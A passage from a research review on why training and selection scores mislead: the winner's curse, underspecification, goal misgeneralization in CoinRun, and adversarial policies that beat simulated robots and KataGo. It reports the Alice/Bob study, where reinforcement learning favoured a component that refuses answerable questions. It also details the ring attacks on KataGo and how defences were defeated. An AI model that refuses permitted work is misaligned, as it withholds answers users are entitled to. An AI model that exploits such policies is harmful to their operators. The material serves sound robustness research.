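| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Later satellite photographs | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| New wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The first two correlations look almost identical across all models, but among the finalists, accuracy on familiar data would predict accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 far better than accuracy on the satellite photographs.

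Training scores are therefore more useful for discarding weak candidates than for choosing between strong ones. Among ten finalists from the pool in which the correlation was 0.9, choosing the one with the highest training score gains only 0.14 of the full pool's standard deviation in deployment. Choosing with a perfect test of deployment performance would gain 0.69, because the finalists still differ considerably in deployment. Range restriction may also help explain why training reward was such a poor guide to Zhou and colleagues' humanoid checkpoints, most of which came after the reward had levelled off.

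Range restriction brings a correlation closer to zero but can't make it negative. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found a correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs once accuracy reached the level of an ordinary model, which is close to what range restriction would produce. Teney and colleagues and Salaudeen and colleagues found strong reversals, which need another explanation, such as misleading clues in the training data.

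### How a held-out test wears out

Developers can test the finalists under held-out conditions instead, but if they use the scores to choose a policy, the winner's curse affects those scores too. Suppose 100 policies that each truly succeed half the time are tested on the same 100 held-out episodes. The best will score about 62.5%. Rerunning those episodes in a deterministic simulator will reproduce the same inflated score. If the developers then train variants of the winner and compare them on the same episodes, they may favour policies that fit the peculiarities of those episodes. The test becomes less reliable even if no policy trains on it, because its results influence which rewards the developers try, which runs they continue and when they stop.

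Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. By the end, scores were 13 to 20 points too high in loops that reused 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high in loops that reused 256. The experiment selected instructions rather than trained policies, but developers who compare checkpoints on one fixed test select in the same way.

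In one follow-up, the models started with instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, they appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but their accuracy on held-out questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Hu and Tang also suggest that a lucky winner can block later progress because a better successor has to beat its inflated score, but their experiments don't establish how often this happens.

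A larger test gave more accurate scores but didn't always lead to a better choice. Using 256 questions instead of 16 improved the final instructions for question classification but didn't detectably improve them for grade-school mathematics. With a fixed budget, a larger test also leaves fewer runs for trying new candidates. With 256 questions, GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, had found only three candidates when its initial budget ran out.

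When a validation set is very small, a wide enough search can find a model that does well on it by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of correcting image classifiers, using validation data that usually contained only two images from each minority group. The validation scores substantially overestimated the final results, and on harder datasets they sometimes led to the wrong choice of hyperparameters.

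The most reliable remedy is to keep some test cases out of every decision until only one candidate remains. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring only the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. It also cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still about as large as many of the gains. For simulated policies, new seeds can provide the fresh cases. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to the seed numbers used for tuning so that none is reused in the evaluation.

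A policy that succeeds in 16 of 20 runs has a measured success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 56% to 94%. Publishing the interval shows how uncertain a score from 20 runs is. It doesn't correct for the winner's curse, because an interval calculated from the runs used to select the policy is centred on an inflated score. The same problem arises when a company tests several private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best result. The interval should come from the final test, and near a 50% success rate it takes about 385 runs to narrow it to 5 percentage points either way. If the policy fails that test and the developers choose another from the pool, they need new cases to test it without the same bias.

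## Why equal training scores can hide different behaviour in new environments

A final test on unused episodes measures a policy's performance only under the conditions those episodes sample. Two policies with equal true scores under those conditions may behave very differently elsewhere. The cause is often underspecification, which means that many different policies fit the training data. Something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which of them a training run produces.

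### Many solutions to one training problem

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from epidemic forecasting. It uses a standard model in which β measures how fast infected people pass on a disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this rate, but not β and D separately.

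Early infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both with a transmission rate β of 0.3 and an infectious period D of 10 days, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both forecasts match the early counts, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. The starting value of D in the fitting program can affect which forecast it produces. D'Amour and colleagues got widely varying forecasts by changing only that value.

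A training pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model) is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on other data, because nothing in the pipeline favours the ones that will still do well. Testing on ordinary held-out data reveals overfitting, since an overfitted model does worse on it, but not underspecification, since all of these models do well.

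### What changes when only the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model many times with different seeds and comparing the copies on stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to probe for a particular weakness. In one case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
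|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 copies would classify about 25% of the pixelated photographs correctly and the worst about 14%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on altered ones. The narrow range of accuracies on ordinary photographs would weaken that correlation anyway, but it can't explain the wide spread on pixelated ones.

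More pretraining data didn't remove the spread between copies. A larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs across 30 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On photographs with altered contrast, it averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models. On ordinary test sentences, all of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. They also ran stress tests that added spelling mistakes or irrelevant phrases, required numerical reasoning, or used sentences on which common shortcuts fail. Accuracy on ordinary sentences poorly predicted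 which models would do well on most of these tests.

Success on one stress test was also a poor predictor of success on another. HANS, which tests for common shortcuts, had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with the other tests. With a correlation of 0.1, the best of 100 models on one test would be expected to score only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on the other. Related tests were more strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions of the spelling test.

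A policy that is good at everything is hard to find. If performance on five requirements is unrelated, a candidate has a 1 in 32 chance of being in the better half of the pool on all five, so a pool of 100 contains about three such candidates. A developer who tests only one requirement is unlikely to pick one of them.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In an earlier experiment with HANS, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

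On ordinary sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and they were consistent even on individual questions. All 100 answered 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and another 526 incorrectly.

The HANS questions included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Neither sentence implies the other, but they contain the same words, and in the training data such overlap usually means that one sentence follows from the other. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the copy that scored 0% had learned a rule that gave the wrong answer for every pair.

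Accuracy varied much less between copies on five of the six main categories of HANS questions than on the sixth, in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. Overall accuracy on the sixth ranged from 5% to 55%. An average over all of HANS would therefore make the copies look more alike than they were there.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research on these copies, which found that the better ones used sentence structure, while the others did something close to comparing two unordered collections of words. The two groups also lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training error with worse solutions between them. A little more training would probably not turn one type into the other.

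Differences between seeds on a familiar test may mean much less. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller one, the 15% of seeds with the highest validation scores were only 0.09% better than average on the test set. Its test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that the standard deviation of the true error rates was only 0.21 points. Most of the difference between seeds came from the particular questions in the test. The larger BERT was less stable, and most of its variation was real, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points in true error, compared with 2.24 on the test set.

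D'Amour and colleagues checked for the same problem in their image classifiers. On ordinary photographs, the accuracies of copies trained from different seeds varied about as much as they would if errors were randomly distributed among the copies. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracies varied more than chance would easily explain. A developer who ranks the copies by their accuracy on ordinary photographs may be ranking noise, even though the copies differ in ways that matter in other conditions.

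### How many levels an agent needs

An agent in a game can also score well by learning the particular levels it trains on instead of the general skill. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the 16 games of Procgen and measured this effect. Agents trained on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and were then tested on new levels from the same generator. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, with four seeds for each setting.

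Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. The number needed depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a suite of less varied grid worlds.

In many Procgen games, once the training set had passed a certain size, adding levels improved performance even on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

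They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent moved on to the next level only when it completed the current one, and any failure ended the episode. Agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, though they rarely got beyond the 20th. When the researchers tested them on randomly chosen levels, the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general, even though their training scores had risen.

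### The agent that ran past the coin

Even training on 100,000 levels is not enough to make a policy robust if they all share a misleading feature. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. They trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place.

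The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour and reward, so no one could tell from the training score which of the two the agent had learned.

A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could simply mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without such a baseline, a test that counts coins will make an agent that ignores them look moderately good at collecting them.

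Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward its designers intended. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

- p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals.
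- p_dev(τ) is its probability under an arbitrary policy, averaged over possible policies.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in the test environment but its behaviour there is, on average, better explained by a model of goal-directed agents than by a model of systems without goals (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), where τ is the agent's trajectory). In a small gridworld, this measure gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

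In a further experiment, researchers made the end wall permeable. The CoinRun agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there, so it had learned to head right rather than towards the wall. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, however. These estimates were about the same with or without a coin in view, so a developer who relied on them would have had no warning that the coin was missing.

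Training data sometimes don't indicate which goal is intended. In a maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. Either choice was consistent with its training, so a designer who wanted it to collect lines would need training levels that distinguish that goal from reaching yellow objects.

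A small change to the training levels can make an agent more robust to new ones. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was not in its usual place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

### When the best policy in training is the wrong one

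In CoinRun, the intended policy and the faulty one have the same training score. The policy that will do best in new environments can also have a lower training score than others. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map of the zoo.

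In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading maps scores 100% and looking through the windows scores 95%. But if what it has learned about maps works in only 80% of new zoos, looking is the better policy to deploy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

The training zoos leave the robot uncertain about how to read a new map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about which world the robot is in. Each possible world M is consistent with everything seen in training, and a policy's expected return in new conditions is its average over those worlds, weighted by how probable each one is:

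expected return of π = Σ P(M | training data) × J(π, M)

Suppose the map is equally likely to mean that the otters are on the left or on the right. A robot that goes left has an expected success rate of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while one that looks through the windows succeeds 95% of the time in either case. Looking is therefore the best policy when the robot doesn't know what the map means. If it did know, going straight to the otters would be better, because it would succeed every time.

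Ghosh and colleagues call this decision problem an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't observe everything that matters. Here, it can't observe which world it is in. The formula gives the true expected return only if the probabilities given to the possible worlds are right. In practice, nobody can list all the worlds a robot might encounter, so developers can only approximate that return.

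A simple task also shows the effect in a trained agent. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must name its category, losing a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer. A standard learning algorithm produced an agent that always repeats its first guess. On new pictures, that agent did worse than two variants with the same training performance, one that guesses at random after a mistake and one that tries the remaining categories in order of probability.

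Suppose there are ten categories, an episode allows 20 guesses, and the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The agent that repeats its first guess loses 20 points on every picture it gets wrong, an average of 2 points across all new pictures. If the remaining categories are equally likely, the agent that tries them one by one loses about 5 points on each of those pictures, an average of 0.5 across all new pictures. This difference doesn't show up on the training pictures, because an agent that has learned them never needs a second guess.

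One response is to account for this uncertainty during training. LEEP, a method by Ghosh and colleagues, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them into one. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat a standard agent on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth.

The standard agent, trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, got worse on new levels as training went on and eventually performed worse than the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Choosing an earlier checkpoint from a run like the standard agent's might recover little more than random play.

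The zookeeper example also shows why it is risky to discard weak candidates based on training scores. A developer who keeps only policies that score at least 98% in training will discard the robot that looks through the windows before any later test can evaluate it.

### Alice and Bob

Training can even make a model worse at the same task in another setting. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, explain how this could happen if a language model behaves like a mixture of several policies. The probability that it gives response y to prompt x is then

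π_w(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x)

Each πᵢ is a component policy, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The model behaves as if it picked component i with probability wᵢ and then answered as that component would.

Suppose that reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Let rᵢ be component i's average reward on the training prompts and R the average reward of the whole mixture. The researchers write each weight as wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ), which keeps the weights positive, and let training adjust the numbers ηᵢ in the direction that raises R fastest. Each of them then changes at the rate

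dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Components that earn more than the average reward, R, gain weight, and those that earn less lose it. As the weaker components shrink, R rises, so a component has to earn more to keep its weight. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every component earning less than the maximum reward eventually falls to zero. The equation does not depend on how a component behaves on prompts outside training.

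They also prove that among components tied for the highest reward, those that start with more weight grow faster. This follows from the factor wᵢ, which makes the update larger for a component that already has more weight. Suppose one component works only on the training prompts and another works everywhere. If they earn equal rewards in training and the narrower one starts with more weight, training increases its lead.

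To test the idea, the researchers built a model with two components, named Alice and Bob. Each prompt was a multiple-choice science question with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the component's name, which shows which one was active.

The experiment began by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 example responses to 375 questions, with one response per question for each combination of name and label. The model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Next, reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, rewarded correct answers regardless of the name.

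The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The model had not lost the ability to answer, since its accuracy under label A was close to the 65.1% that the original Gemma model scored before any of this training. Other models gave the same pattern, with averages over five runs:

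| Model | Label A, before and after | Label B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

The effect did not depend on the artificial labels. In another version, Alice answered the science questions and refused reading-comprehension questions, while Bob did the reverse. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on reading-comprehension questions from 17.2% to 34.3% and lowered accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

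Names weren't necessary either. One component reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and training rewarded only the final answers under label B. The model switched almost entirely to Chinese. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 87% under label B and fell from 55% to 11% under label A.

A larger version had 20 components, each of which answered under three of six labels and refused under the rest. After training on labels A, D and F, the model scored about 60% on those and zero on B, C and E. This matters for language models because developers train them on selected tasks and then release them for a much wider range.

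Regular retraining on recent tasks did not solve the problem in another version of the experiment, which used years as labels. The model had three components, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused any later ones. After training on 2025 questions, the model mostly used the component that stopped at 2025. Further training on 2026 questions shifted it to the one that stopped at 2026. Each round improved accuracy for the year it covered, but accuracy for 2027 remained at zero.

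Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures in by teaching the models to refuse in particular settings, then showed that later training could favour a component that refuses. They describe the experiments as small and synthetic, and don't claim that natural failures work in the same way. They varied the model, the labels and the names separately, but found it difficult to change all the artificial features at once. The proof also assumes that the components stay fixed, whereas ordinary training can change what each of them does. The experiments show that performance can collapse in other settings while the training score rises, but they don't estimate how often this happens in models that nobody designed to fail.

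### Flaws that selection can and cannot avoid

Choosing among candidates helps only if some of them lack the flaw and a test can show which ones. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT meet both conditions, because a modest number of swapped sentences would distinguish a copy that always fails from one that is right two-thirds of the time. The robot policies for peg insertion also meet them. Policies trained from different seeds used different techniques, and a test with noisy actions helped the researchers choose between them.

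Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across seeds, so there was no choice between CoinRun agents that behaved differently. Both "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels, but training repeatedly produced agents that went right. A training problem can thus have many solutions even when repeated training runs produce only one of them.

Training more candidates is more likely to help if the flaw depends on the random seed than if all the runs share its cause. Suppose each seed has a 90% chance of producing the flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 seeds avoids it is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the flaw comes from something all 20 runs share, such as the position of the coin, the chance may be close to zero however many seeds the developers try. In Barzdukas and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy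 under label B was zero in all five runs, so choosing the best run would have helped only under the familiar label A, where accuracy varied by several points.

Some candidates can also share a flaw that others lack. D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT models from the same pretraining run tended to perform similarly on many stress tests, even when they were fine-tuned separately. Twenty fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may therefore share a weakness that copies of another don't have. If all the candidates fail a test, varying an earlier stage of training may be more useful than repeating the last stage with more seeds.

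D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a model must behave wrongly to perform well on the training data. They mention a skin cancer diagnosis system that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, a model that ignored them would have scored lower on the training data. Selecting by that score would favour models that relied on the ink, and they would fail on patients whom no doctor had examined yet.

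If the training data are consistent with the right behaviour but don't determine it, requiring that behaviour may not reduce performance. D'Amour and colleagues found that models for predicting kidney injury relied on the time of day when hospitals ordered blood tests, and that the degree of reliance varied with the random seed. A model they trained without the time stamps predicted equally well on ordinary data. Because hospitals have different routines, removing the input is safer than searching the trained models for one that uses it less.

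Combining the candidate policies instead of choosing one does not always solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that a plain mixture of separately trained policies did better on new mazes than a single policy, though not as well as LEEP. But an average includes the bad candidates too, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that it may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen model. A mixture also fails when all its policies share the same flaw, such as running past the coin.

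## Why a policy that beats its training opponents can lose to others

Unlike a new game level or an altered photograph, an opponent can react to the policy it faces. An opponent that knows the policy well can steer the game towards the situations the policy handles worst. A policy can therefore win almost all its training games and still lose regularly to a player that loses to nearly everyone else.

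### Best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the training opponents play rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A policy that always plays paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a game, while one that picks each move with equal probability averages 0. A developer who chooses by training score will deploy the policy that always plays paper, but it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. The random policy would average 0 against that opponent.

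The best response to a policy is whichever opponent earns the most against it, so scissors is the best response to paper. A policy's exploitability is how much this opponent gains compared with perfect play:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff of opponent π′ against policy π, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the opponent's average payoff if both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 and random play has 0.

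The paper player may still be the better choice if few opponents exploit it. Suppose a share q of the opponents in deployment always play scissors and the rest resemble the training pool. The paper player then averages 0.4(1 − q) − q points a game, which is more than random play averages if q is below 2/7, about 29%. The share of scissors players may grow after release, because opponents can learn from earlier games and tell each other what works.

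Rock-paper-scissors is also intransitive, because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. No ranking can place each of the three above the one it beats, so systems that give each policy a single rating have trouble with intransitive games.

In a large game, developers can't test a policy against every possible opponent, but they can train an opponent to beat it. Once the policy is fixed, it is part of the opponent's environment, so training the opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The trained opponent is called an adversarial policy, and the policy it attacks is called the victim. The adversarial policy's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since the best possible opponent does at least as well. If the attack fails, the victim may be robust, or the adversarial policy may have been poorly trained.

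### What self-play doesn't practise

A policy trained by self-play can still be exploitable, even though its opponent improves along with it and should exploit its mistakes. In an idealised version of self-play, each player repeatedly learns the best response to everything the other has done so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this converges to play that nobody can exploit. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) lists several reasons why real training can fall short. The learning algorithm may never find a best response, or the network may be unable to represent perfect play. Training can also cycle, as when a rock player learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, or settle in a local equilibrium, where small changes help neither player but a completely different strategy would.

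Self-play also visits only the positions that its own players produce. If an odd strategy loses to any sensible reply, both copies of the agent soon stop using it, so they no longer practise replying to it. The network's evaluation of the resulting positions then generalizes from other positions, and further self-play doesn't correct any errors because the positions never come up.

### Opponents that win by falling over

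In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how trained policies fare against new opponents in contests between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker to cross a finish line. The victims had trained by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and could observe a victim's actions but not its network's internals.

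The resulting blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a false reading that always placed the blocker near its usual starting point. This "masked" runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, so the attack had worked through what the runner observed. Against a normal blocker, the masked runner did much worse than before, losing 78% of its games.

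Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the victims. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo contests, though they won 30% to 50% in some match-ups of a penalty shootout. Attackers had less success with four-legged robots because they had fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim's observations.

In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Two other victims were trained from different seeds, and the attackers trained against them won only 62% and 45% of their games, less often than normal opponents did. So policies from the same training method can differ in how easy they are to exploit.

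Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker. This cut the blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to deal with a normal one. Mixing both kinds of opponent reduced the forgetting, but the normal blocker still won 57% of its games, more than before the retraining. When the researchers repeated the attack against the retrained runners, new attackers won at least as often as the original had, though they had to switch to lying down where the runner would trip over them.

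### How an amateurish player beat KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy, so their weaknesses might have reflected limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, then the best publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, try to surround territory, and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

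The attacker started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early checkpoints of KataGo first and stronger ones later, because it would have learned very little from losing every game.

The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones inside territory that KataGo treated as its own. KataGo then passed too early, and under the computer scoring rules in use it got no points for that area. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games to an attacker trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

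They repeated the attack against the patched program and got a different strategy. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

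Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

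The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs, although KataGo beats professionals. A round-robin tournament among KataGo's own checkpoints would have included no opponent that played like this. Developing the attack took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, but a person could then use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

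An attack trained against one policy can be a poor test of another. Attackers that beat KataGo's latest checkpoint also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. Attackers trained against that early checkpoint did badly against the later two. The fully trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, yet people have since beaten both by playing the attacker's ring-building strategy themselves. Comparing candidates fairly would therefore mean training a new attacker against each.

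### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. By May 2023 the old attacker lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But the attacker was then trained further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the ring. Another attacker learned a new strategy that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions stops KataGo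 from recapturing.

In a second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest in self-play. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but lost to the last one and to a new one from outside the nine rounds. The new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, and was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo.

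The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this fails for large rings. The researchers trained a transformer by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, but it also lost to ring attacks.

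The attackers' win rate depended heavily on search. The table's figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
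| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds seem to have given nearly no protection at 512 visits but quite effective protection at 4,096, at least against the fresh attacker. Even 512 visits is a demanding test, since Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for KataGo's December 2023 network. The original attacker progressed quite quickly from beating KataGo at low search to beating it at high search, while the fresh one stopped improving at 4%. The defence therefore made it harder to extend a new attack to high search, but the last of the nine attackers shows that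 this was still possible.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, because defending against any one known attack takes little compute. Finding the attacks is harder. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The rings also differed in size, position and the stones inside them, and a defence against one variant didn't work well against the next, although people found all the variants about equally easy to handle.

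### Newer Go networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and played each 30 times against Wang and colleagues' original attacker. The attacker beat the mixed network in 23.91% of games and a purely convolutional one in 70.44%. The improvement is large, but KataGo's defended versions had also done well against the original attacker before new attackers beat them.

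Self-play can't be the whole cause of the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues considered it a likely one after their transformer failed. Both of Ju and colleagues' networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games. A lack of examples could explain the weakness in both self-play and human-trained networks if large rings are also rare in human games.

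KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, says the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. Greater average strength doesn't rule out an attacker trained to beat them, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first attacks succeeded.

### Partners with different habits

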